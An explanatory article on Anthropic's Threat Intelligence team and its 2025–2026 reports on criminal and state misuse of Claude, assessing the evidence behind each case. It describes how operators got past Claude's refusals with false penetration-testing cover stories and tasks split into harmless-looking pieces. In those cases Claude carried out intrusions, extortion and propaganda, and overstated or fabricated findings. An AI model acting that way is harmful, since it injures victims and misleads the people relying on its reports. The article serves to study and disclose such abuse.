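# Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team and its reports on malicious use of Claude

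## The team and how it investigates misuse

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. People use Claude in a chat application, through Claude Code (a coding agent that can run commands and carry out multi-step tasks), or through an API, which lets other software call the model. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates people and groups, called threat actors by security specialists, who use these products for crime, espionage, propaganda or other harm. It publishes some of the cases. The team belongs to Safeguards, the part of Anthropic that detects, blocks and investigates misuse.

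Anthropic gives no founding date on the team's page. The first public case report dates from March 2025, and the *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes "a dedicated team" that looks for sophisticated real-world misuse. The August report also covers bans from October 2024, but those were automated, so they are poor evidence of when the investigators started work.

Anthropic hires investigators by type of abuse. *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* is a job advert for people who investigate hacking. *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator* covers fraud, scams, account abuse and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a lab does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission. The case reports come from the Safeguards team. A separate security function, also called Threat Intelligence, deals with attackers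 who target Anthropic itself.

Jacob Klein leads that team and represents it publicly. According to his RSA Conference speaker profile, *Jacob Klein*, he previously built the trust and safety organization at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and before that worked on threat intelligence and violent extremism at Google. His team also attacks Anthropic's safeguards to find new ways around them.

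Klein has made much the same point since 2025, that one person with AI agents can do what used to take a skilled team. He told The Verge this in August 2025, in remarks that OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* reproduces. Vibe-hacking means directing an AI agent towards a general goal in an intrusion and leaving most of the technical steps to it. At a security summit in April 2026, which SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026) covered, Klein said the human attacker had become "the supervisor" and that he hoped other AI labs would be as open about misuse as Anthropic. He has also said plainly that such cases of misuse are very rare on the platform. His talks draw on cases that his team thought worth a deep investigation, so they are decent evidence of what the most capable abusers can do with Claude but weak evidence of what an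 ordinary criminal gets out of it.

### From a lead to a set of accounts

Several automatic safeguards can stop an abuser before an investigator opens a case. Klein and his colleague Alex Moix described them in an August 2025 Anthropic video, and Hugging Face hosts a transcript. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and automated models called classifiers flag or block prohibited requests and outputs. Other rules check prompts for suspicious text, and further checks examine how an account signed up. Anthropic also exchanges information about known bad actors with governments and technology firms.

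Investigations start with leads from many sources. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report, describes a case from that May in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. The subject and the institution together worried Anthropic enough to look further, and investigators found a platform selling scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. An outside group, All Eyes on Wagner, tipped Anthropic off about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

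Investigators also search for misuse without a tip, which they call threat hunting. That is how they found GTG-2002, an extortionist who used Claude Code in the summer of 2025. To investigate North Korean IT workers who held jobs under false identities, Anthropic began with public reporting and found more accounts through private exchanges with other organizations.

Those exchanges often consist of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as domains or file signatures, that others can use to recognize the same attacker. When a North Korean hacking group opened four accounts in October 2024, automated checks banned two of them at once, and the group abandoned the rest without sending a prompt. Anthropic does not say what triggered the checks, but the group was using addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had reported.

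Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in December 2024, finds patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation. A language model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as the user's task and the language used. Software converts the task descriptions into numerical vectors and uses these to group descriptions with similar meanings into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, with instructions to leave out private details, and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. Clio discards very small clusters because they could identify individuals. Analysts browse the summaries instead of reading transcripts, but for safety investigations a small number of authorized staff can trace a cluster back to accounts.

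In an early case, Clio, a tool built to find groups of similar conversations, found a network of accounts using near-identical prompts to write spam for search engines. Each request looked harmless on its own. In the August 2025 report, Anthropic also credits Clio with finding a Russian-speaking malware developer, but doesn't explain how a tool that looks for groups picked out one person.

Once they have a lead, investigators work out which accounts belong to the same person or group. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Investigators connect accounts through shared infrastructure, such as a common VPN exit point, through templates and code that recur across sessions, and through details that users reveal by accident. Operators at Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their identities, but they named their employers in conversation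 and left official footers on their documents.

### Attribution and the GTG numbers

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. Anthropic often labels its attributions as low, medium or high confidence but does not define these levels. In intelligence work, they usually describe the quality of the evidence rather than the probability that the conclusion is correct.

Each confidence level applies to one judgement, and a single case can involve several. For a Chinese operation that wrote briefings on dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor working for government clients. For another, which tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, it had low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was responsible. Sometimes Anthropic does not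 name an actor, as with work on a Chinese anti-torpedo system that it could not tie to any specific organization.

In most published cases, Anthropic also gives each actor a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number, its internal label for an actor it has seen abusing AI. The numbers had four digits in 2025 and have five in the September 2026 report. In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) still used "GTG-1002" for the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Three months later, Anthropic wrote "GTG-10002, as previously reported", without mentioning any renumbering.

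GTG-10002 is almost certainly the same group as GTG-1002. Anthropic credits GTG-10002 with building its own autonomous attack framework, which is what made GTG-1002 notable. In the other September labels, every number that begins with 1 belongs to a China-based actor, every 2 to a Russian one and every 3 to an Iranian one. The second digit seems to track the kind of activity: 0 for all the cases in the hacking chapter, 4 for influence operations and much of the surveillance, 6 for distillation and 7 for weapons. If so, Anthropic inserted a 0 for hacking into the old number. This scheme is inferred from the labels and has at least one exception, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic labeled GTG-04001.

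### Bans and what follows them

Anthropic bans the accounts it can link to the actor and shares what it knows when the harm extends beyond its own products. After investigating data thieves it linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, it contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. The September write-ups mention partners far more often than victims. Anthropic publishes some indicators in the report and shares others privately with the company best placed to use them. For example, it gave Apple and Google details of how a network of deceptive dating apps evaded app-store review.

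Banning a user cuts off their access to Claude but does little else. The operator of the platform for virus researchers was back within days. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Banning him stopped further development, but the finished system runs on local models and stayed in place.

The more lasting result of these investigations is better detection. After the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity, and after the case involving North Korean workers, it improved its tools for matching known indicators against accounts. Guru and colleagues describe similar changes to classifiers after they mapped the behaviour of 832 banned accounts onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. None of these write-ups gives detection rates from before and after the changes,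 so outsiders cannot verify the improvement.

The team's findings also inform Anthropic's usage rules. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a revised Usage Policy, effective that September, with a new section listing prohibited ways of compromising computers, networks and infrastructure. The policy still allowed security work such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. In the announcement, Anthropic named malware creation and cyberattacks among the risks of AI agents and cited the team's March 2025 threat report for details. The announcement came before the August report, so it did not cite the extortion case.

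### What the team cannot see

Anthropic may see a propaganda campaign while someone is still choosing targets and writing the material, whereas a social media company usually detects it once the posts are circulating. But Anthropic says its visibility ends once an influence operation goes live, and that it then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. To estimate a campaign's reach, it uses the Breakout Scale, whose six categories range from content confined to one community on one platform to wide public exposure.

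Other parts of an operation never pass through Claude. Actors plan offline or switch to another company's model. Some route requests through services with zero data retention, so investigators can't examine the content later. When hackers use a customer's stolen API key, their traffic looks like the customer's. Even what investigators can read may be unreliable. A platform for manipulating Malaysian politics had dashboards showing millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify because the operator's own tools had produced the numbers.

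This matters most for claims about uplift, Anthropic's term for how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. The company judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. But it observes only what actors do with Claude, and has to estimate what they would have managed alone or with a different model. That estimate is easy when someone who knows no Arabic holds long conversations in Syrian dialect, but much harder when the actor was already a skilled hacker.

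### Millions of bans, a few dozen cases

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals on a separate site, its Transparency Hub. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The number of bans rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, for which the January edition lists 1.45 million. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

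Anthropic bans accounts for reasons other than crime, so the eightfold rise in bans does not show that crime rose as much. Its help page for banned users lists sign-ups from unsupported countries and breaches of the terms of service as grounds for a ban, alongside repeated violations of the Usage Policy. Until August 2025 the Hub mentioned only the Usage Policy, but the 2026 editions add the terms of service and the regional rules. Resellers who open accounts by the thousand may explain part of the rise, but Anthropic does not break the total down by reason. Overturned bans came to about one in ten appeals in early 2026, up from one in 24 in late 2024, which could mean more mistaken bans or a different mix of people appealing.

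The totals measure how much enforcement Anthropic does. The case reports describe how particular actors worked, and Anthropic chooses cases that are notable and new; it wrote in September 2026 that they "aren't typical misuse". Readers cannot determine from either how common serious misuse is. That would require a random sample of accounts, graded by harm, which Anthropic has not published alongside the cases.

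### Why Anthropic publishes, and how its rivals compare

Anthropic says it publishes the reports because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It hopes that other developers will recognize the same patterns on their platforms, and that governments and civil society will learn about new threats earlier. These are good reasons, but the reports also support arguments in which Anthropic has a stake. It follows its biology cases with a call for verified access and data retention, and it accuses competitors in its distillation cases. That doesn't make the cases false, but it is a reason to care which ones outsiders can check.

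OpenAI and Google's Threat Intelligence Group publish comparable work. OpenAI has reported on malicious use since early 2024, including in February, June and October 2025. Google's group published reports in January and November 2025 and in February 2026. Anthropic published case reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next came ten months later, and Constantin (2026) covered it in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* on 10 September 2026. A disclosure about distillation in February and the June study of banned accounts came out in between.

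All three companies have published indicators, but unevenly. Google also investigates break-ins at victim organizations through its security business Mandiant, so it can examine malware in use instead of inferring everything from conversations with a model. Anthropic's September report includes indicators for many of the hacking and propaganda cases. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and biological agents, explaining that the people involved are working scientists who may have intended no harm, so outsiders can do very little to check those cases.

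Anthropic has been more alarmed than OpenAI or Google about how much AI helps attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI said threat actors were adding AI to old methods to work faster, but were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google's group wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve a breakthrough that changed the threat landscape. Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially, and by September 2026 it held that AI had "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between states and lone operators.

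Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI and Google less than it seems to. In the same September report, Anthropic concedes that none of its hacking cases depended on a wholly new technique. It claims instead that familiar attacks now take so little effort that one person can run dozens at once. OpenAI and Google were mostly addressing novelty. Their judgements also predate most of the operations in Anthropic's report, which runs to August 2026, so they can't be read as assessments of it.

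## The March and August 2025 reports: propaganda for hire, extortion and fraud

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) has "March 2025" in its title, but the company posted it on 23 April. It covers four cases, which Anthropic chose because they illustrated new trends. Anthropic confirmed real-world activity in only one of them, a commercial propaganda service.

### Propaganda for hire

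The operator of this "influence-as-a-service" business ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. The Hacker News (2025), quoting a longer write-up by Anthropic's Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, reported at least four campaigns. Accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation. They pushed messages about energy security to Europeans and about cultural identity to Iranians. They also supported Albanian figures, criticized opposition figures in an unnamed European country, and backed politicians and development projects in Kenya. Anthropic thought the campaigns looked like the work of state-affiliated clients but could not confirm who was paying.

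The operator kept a structured file on each persona, recording its attributes, its past interactions and the themes it was meant to promote. Claude compared other people's posts with the persona's politics and the client's aims, then decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore each one. Claude wrote the comments in the persona's voice and native language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the results. When other users accused an account of being a bot, its instructions were to reply with humour or sarcasm. Anthropic considered the most novel part of the operation to be its use of Claude to decide when accounts should engage.

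The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The operator seems not to have minded, since the accounts mostly pushed moderate views and were meant to last. The engagement figure counts the real accounts that the bots interacted with, so it measures the bots' activity. A bot that likes a stranger's post has engaged with that account even if nobody notices. Nothing Anthropic published shows that the clients changed anyone's mind.

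In the other three cases, Anthropic saw the preparations but could not tell whether they worked. A skilled developer who wanted to break into security cameras with leaked passwords used Claude to rewrite a scraping toolkit and to process posts from Telegram groups that share stealer logs. These logs are bundles of passwords and browser data that malware takes from infected computers. Fraudsters posing as hiring managers targeted job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. They pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would.

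The last case involved a novice who built tools for remote access and doxing (exposing someone's private information). With Claude's help, the novice turned a simple script generator into a malware builder with a graphical interface, and added facial recognition and dark-web scanning to a basic toolkit that was probably obtained off the shelf. Anthropic concluded that AI could "flatten the learning curve" for criminals. However, it had not confirmed that anyone deployed the malware, and the added features don't show that the tools worked. Anthropic banned the accounts in all four cases and said the cases had informed its controls, but didn't name a specific change.

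### GTG-2002: extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's August report contains ten case studies. The first describes GTG-2002, a cybercriminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic wrote that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

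The attacker ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and kept standing instructions in a file that gave Claude context for every interaction. In the file, the attacker falsely claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts, and included preferred attack methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Such a cover story is useful because real security testers use many of the same techniques.

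Claude Code first scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an organization's network from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins, it found important servers, extracted passwords and advised on how to reach further systems. It disguised attack tools as legitimate software to get them past antivirus programs, and when a disguise failed, it suggested others. It then extracted and organized the stolen data, which included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export rules.

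GTG-2002 threatened to publish its victims' files without encrypting them, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt files and sell back the key. Claude analyzed the victims' financial records to set the ransom and wrote notes with exact figures and threats based on the regulations in each victim's industry. Victims saw the notes when their machines started up. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also drafted "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organization with selling its data or extorting the individuals named in it.

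The human set the goal and supplied the preferred methods. By Anthropic's account, Claude decided how best to get into networks, which data to take, how much to ask for and how to word the threat. Klein went further in the Verge interview that OODA Loop quotes, saying Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Readers can't test that claim, because the transcripts in the report are simulations written by Anthropic's team and don't show how often the attacker stepped in or overruled Claude.

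Klein also used the condition "if you're a sophisticated actor" to preface his point that one person could replace a team, so GTG-2002 is poor evidence about beginners. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* reads the case the same way: AI gave this attacker speed and scale more than knowledge.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* called the scheme the most profitable AI crime to date, but conceded that no outsider knew how much the hacker had extorted or how many victims had paid. Klein said the campaign appeared to come from one person outside the United States. The count of 17 organizations is also uncertain. The full report uses the phrase "potentially affecting", but in a web summary published alongside it, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the attacker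 "targeted" 17 organizations, and an organization can be targeted without being breached. Gizmodo also reports that the operation lasted over three months, while Anthropic's report gives one month. Both could be true if Anthropic counted only the most recent victims.

The press coverage had no source besides Anthropic. *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, and the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* both attribute the details to the company. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) accepted Anthropic's account and called what it described "scary" and a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier. One of his readers suspected that Anthropic was overselling its agent's role, because calling an agent dangerous also makes it sound powerful.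 The suspicion about motive is fair, but no evidence has emerged that Anthropic made up or inflated the case.

Along with the new classifier, Anthropic added a second detection method to its standard enforcement and shared technical indicators with partners. Three months later, it disclosed GTG-1002, a more autonomous campaign.

### How "vibe hacking" spread

Anthropic did not coin the term "vibe hacking", which it credited to security researchers. The term derives from "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let a model write it. According to the opinion article *Vibe Hacking*, WIRED was already reporting in June 2025 that AI experts were worried about vibe hacking. Anthropic used the term in the heading of its first August case, and news outlets picked it up from there.

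The same opinion article mixes up three of Anthropic's cases by describing the extortionist as a lone North Korean with only basic coding skills. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, object to the term itself because most of what the model does is ordinary programming rather than hacking. They are probably right about the typical user of a criminal forum, but their objection fits GTG-2002 less well, since by Anthropic's account Claude Code was working inside victims' networks.

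### North Korean workers and a ransomware seller

Anthropic uses two other August cases to support a stronger claim, that AI now lets people do technical work they could not do at all on their own. In one, North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies, in breach of international sanctions. Claude helped them invent careers, tailor CVs, pass interviews and coding tests, and then do the work. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes.

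Frontend development, which is building the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61% of the workers' activity on Claude. General programming and scripting made up 26%, interview preparation 10% and server-side development 3%. Anthropic judged about 80% of their usage to be consistent with active employment, so they used Claude more for doing jobs than for getting them. The company doesn't define its unit of activity and describes the number of accounts only as large.

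Anthropic described these workers as completely dependent on AI. It believes they could not write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. Its simulated prompts include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley means. Anthropic argues that before AI, North Korea had to train such workers for years at elite universities, and the number it could train limited the scheme. But Anthropic also notes that the scheme is older than language models, and the workers may use Claude heavily to save time rather than because they lack the skills. Anthropic thinks each operator can now probably hold several jobs at once, which would be a reason to give Claude even simple tasks they could do themselves.

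The second case is GTG-5004, a seller based in the UK who had been advertising ransomware on dark-web forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400. A kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller claimed in the listings that the products were for education and research only.

Anthropic wrote that the seller did "not appear capable" of implementing the encryption or the evasion techniques without Claude. In the web summary, Anthropic first writes that the seller "appears" dependent on AI, then drops the hedge and writes that the seller "could not" build or repair the core components alone. A reader of Schneier's blog called this a very bold claim and asked whether the malware worked. Anthropic describes the malware as capable, based on a technical analysis, and prints screenshots of the sales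 posts. Those posts are good evidence that someone offered the product, but they don't show that anyone bought it or used it against a victim.

The North Korean case led Anthropic to improve its matching of known indicators, and after GTG-5004 the company introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware.

### Could they have done it without Claude?

Chat logs are decent evidence of what someone doesn't understand. If a user keeps pasting in error messages and asking for repairs, and never spots a mistake unaided, they probably can't read the code. But the logs show little about the skills the user already has, or whether they could have bought ready-made code or hired a programmer instead.

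One of Anthropic's smaller August cases shows that a skilled person can still rely heavily on Claude. The Russian-speaking malware developer whom Clio helped to find knew the inner workings of Windows well but depended on Claude to write much of the code. Judging only by the requests for code, this person might have looked much like GTG-5004. The report contains little evidence from outside Anthropic, but in this case samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took the uploads, which came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, as a sign of possible use against victims, though malware authors also upload their own files to see whether antivirus programs catch them.

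To measure what AI adds, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet, then had both groups attempt the same five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Anthropic has no comparable trial for the criminals in its reports, and could hardly run one.

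The closest evidence on hacking gives some support to Anthropic's claim. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on an in-person contest in which participants solved security puzzles with AI. People with little contest experience but a lot of experience with AI achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate contest experience who were new to AI solved few puzzles. So skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security skill, at least on puzzles with a clear answer. Breaking into a real organization and getting paid for it takes longer and is more complicated than solving such puzzles.

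Hughes and colleagues studied criminals directly, and their findings weigh against Anthropic's claim. They collected 97,895 underground forum threads that mentioned AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. Those who benefited mostly knew how to program already, and they used AI much as legitimate developers do, to save time on routine code. Forum members also complained that tricks for bypassing mainstream models' safeguards tended to stop working within days, which is independent evidence that the safeguards hinder misuse.

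The researchers later extended their data to July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members adopted Claude for coding, again mostly for generic work. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it.

The study by Hughes and colleagues is the best independent test of the low-skill claim so far, but it could have missed someone like GTG-5004. They found their threads by searching for words such as "GPT" and "Claude", so a seller who kept quiet about using AI might not turn up. They concede that the most effective users may have reason not to post, and they left organized crime groups and states out of the study. They also warn that security companies' case studies are far from objective data, because vendors gain by presenting small experiments as a major phenomenon. Both the study and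 Anthropic can be right, because the study describes ordinary forum users and Anthropic picked its cases for being unusual. Anthropic's mistake, if it made one, was to generalize from a few striking users to the claim that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime".

### Known and unknown attackers

Two shorter cases in the August report involve suspected state hackers. In one, a Chinese actor used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnam and appears to have compromised major telecoms providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. The actor used Claude for coding, analysis and advice across 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic based the attribution on the actor's methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets. The actor was expert in several technologies, so the case is not evidence of what beginners can do with Claude.

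The four North Korean accounts from October 2024, which never sent a prompt, belonged to "Contagious Interview", a campaign that sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests with malware hidden inside. Automated checks work well on attackers like this group, whose infrastructure other companies had already exposed, but Anthropic's investigators had to find the Chinese actor by hand. After the Vietnam case, Anthropic added monitoring and new detection systems but didn't describe them.

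The North Korean group continued its campaign after Anthropic kept it off Claude, and developed new malware. Outside researchers whom Anthropic cites say the campaign compromised more than 140 victims worldwide. It is also uncertain what Anthropic prevented, because it could only guess from the group's earlier behaviour what the accounts were for.

### Fraud

The four fraud cases cover different stages of the same trade. One user on a Russian-language forum connected Claude to stealer logs and had it profile victims from their browsing habits. A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to maintain an invite-only shop for stolen credit cards. The shop spread its checks across three card-validation services and delayed them to avoid notice. A Telegram bot for romance scammers had over 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent messages. Anthropic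 found the bot through an independent researcher's lead. The fourth case was a service selling synthetic identities, but Anthropic's account repeats the card-shop entry word for word, so readers learn almost nothing about how the service worked.

Independent evidence supports Anthropic's account more strongly here. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had made the most difference in areas that criminals had already heavily automated, including social media bots and some kinds of romance scam. That fits both the Telegram bot and the propaganda service from the March report. But the scammers aren't necessarily getting rich. On the forums, they complained that victims had grown warier of automated messages and that the market was saturated, and some had gone back to charging more for conversations with a real person.

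## The November 2025 espionage report and the dispute over it

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, covers a single case. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labeled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

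Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" succeeded, and The Verge Today, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that four victims lost sensitive data. Some coverage confused targets with victims. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by claiming that the hackers breached at least 30 organizations, though it is otherwise one of the most useful articles on the case.

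### How the campaign worked

People chose the targets and built the software framework that ran the attacks. The framework split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Claude operated common open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. The framework kept track of progress between sessions, so an attack could continue for days without anyone explaining it to Claude again.

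Claude first mapped a target's systems and looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit one. Once inside, it collected credentials, worked out which systems they gave access to, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. It kept notes throughout. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, for whom the notes would have been useful.

A person had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to take. In a web summary with the same title as the report, Anthropic estimates that human involvement was needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign.

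Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by giving it tasks that each looked harmless and claiming the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They also spread the work over many accounts and hid where their traffic came from. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress about these precautions in December 2025. According to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated check alerted human investigators, who spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them.

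The operators had to check Claude's findings because it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic's full report says Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" fabricated data, while Graham told Congress that the models hallucinated frequently. Anthropic gives no error rate but regards the problem as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

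### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based these estimates on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation.

The report does give times for two examples. Each share below is the person's time divided by the combined time of Claude and the person. The first share column uses the shortest time for each, then the longest time for each. The second shows the lowest and highest shares possible with any combination of those times.

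| Example | Claude | Person | Person's share, like with like | Person's share, any combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% | 1–14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% | 1–14% |

In the first example, people's share of the time is about 3% (two minutes out of 62) or 4% (ten minutes out of 250). Both are well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for people's effort overall. The examples don't necessarily contradict that estimate, because they leave out choosing the target and may leave out much of the checking. But they suggest that Anthropic was not simply counting hours.

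It is hard to tell what Anthropic was counting, because its descriptions differ. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude did 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", and in the web summary that it did that share of "the campaign". Graham applied the figure to tasks in his written testimony and to work "that previously required humans to do" in his spoken testimony. These are different quantities. A share of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. Graham's spoken claim is much stronger, since it implies that people would otherwise have done all of that work by hand. Network scanners ran unattended for hours long before Claude existed, and a hacker who starts one with a script also spends only a few minutes on it.

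The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was "the hardest part of this entire system". The figure measures activity rather than success, so Claude's failed attacks presumably count towards its share, as does the time it spent inventing passwords.

Anthropic argues that the pace of the requests "proves" that the attackers used an autonomous model. The pace is good evidence that software was sending the requests, since nobody can type several a second. But people wrote that software framework, and a fixed script can also send requests quickly, so the pace alone doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

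Klein and Graham both estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. This estimate is more informative because it compares the operation with what the attackers could have done without it. Graham called the estimate preliminary, though, and Anthropic hasn't explained how it arrived at ten.

Klein was more careful in that interview than Anthropic was in its headline. He called the case "the most autonomous misuse we've seen" but added that it was not fully automatic. Anthropic also presented the campaign as an escalation from its summer "vibe hacking" findings, in which it now said humans were "very much still in the loop". Yet in August, Klein had credited Claude with running GTG-2002's extortion from end to end. Both descriptions could be accurate if a person gave the directions and Claude carried them out, but a reader of the August interview would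 have thought humans were less involved.

### A corrected speed and two wordings of the attribution

On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web summary, which had claimed that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The corrected text reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the original overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds. The full report already gave a rate of multiple operations per second, which suggests that someone made the error while writing the summary.

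The full report states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation, while the web summary calls this a judgement made with high confidence. The difference in wording matters because Anthropic had published almost nothing that would let readers judge the attribution themselves.

### No indicators and little evidence about China

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. A consultant who posts as Kostas T summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes at length an offensive security specialist called djnn, who pointed out that the main purpose of such a report is to help others find the attack on their own networks.

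Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. Graham later said that the recipients included other frontier AI labs. Private sharing may well have protected the organizations most likely to encounter the group again, but it did not help other defenders, and it left everyone else unable to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic could have published more; a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had released indicators for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators for several campaigns. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that security experts largely applauded it.

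Anthropic gave most of its evidence for blaming China in interviews and testimony. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that it chose targets China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators worked roughly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham, testifying under oath, mentioned the operators' lunch breaks and said that the network the group used to hide itself had yielded technical evidence.

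Working hours are weak evidence, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could keep the same schedule. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it, and Klein said he could not disclose everything that pointed to China.

Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, rejected the attribution. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), he told a Bloomberg reporter that he was not familiar with the specifics. He called such accusations groundless, said that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, and objected to "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Lin denied the claim but offered no evidence against it, although the headline of The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers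 used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes China as refuting it.

Some security researchers wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model. The Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous researcher, asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would have built something in-house, and suggested that the hackers wanted the publicity as a message to Washington. Graham said they used Claude because American technology was the best available. He also described the hackers' hidden network and many accounts, which makes Saade's theory less likely, since people who want attention don't usually try so hard to avoid detection. The hackers may still have wanted both the technology and the publicity, or not cared much about being caught.

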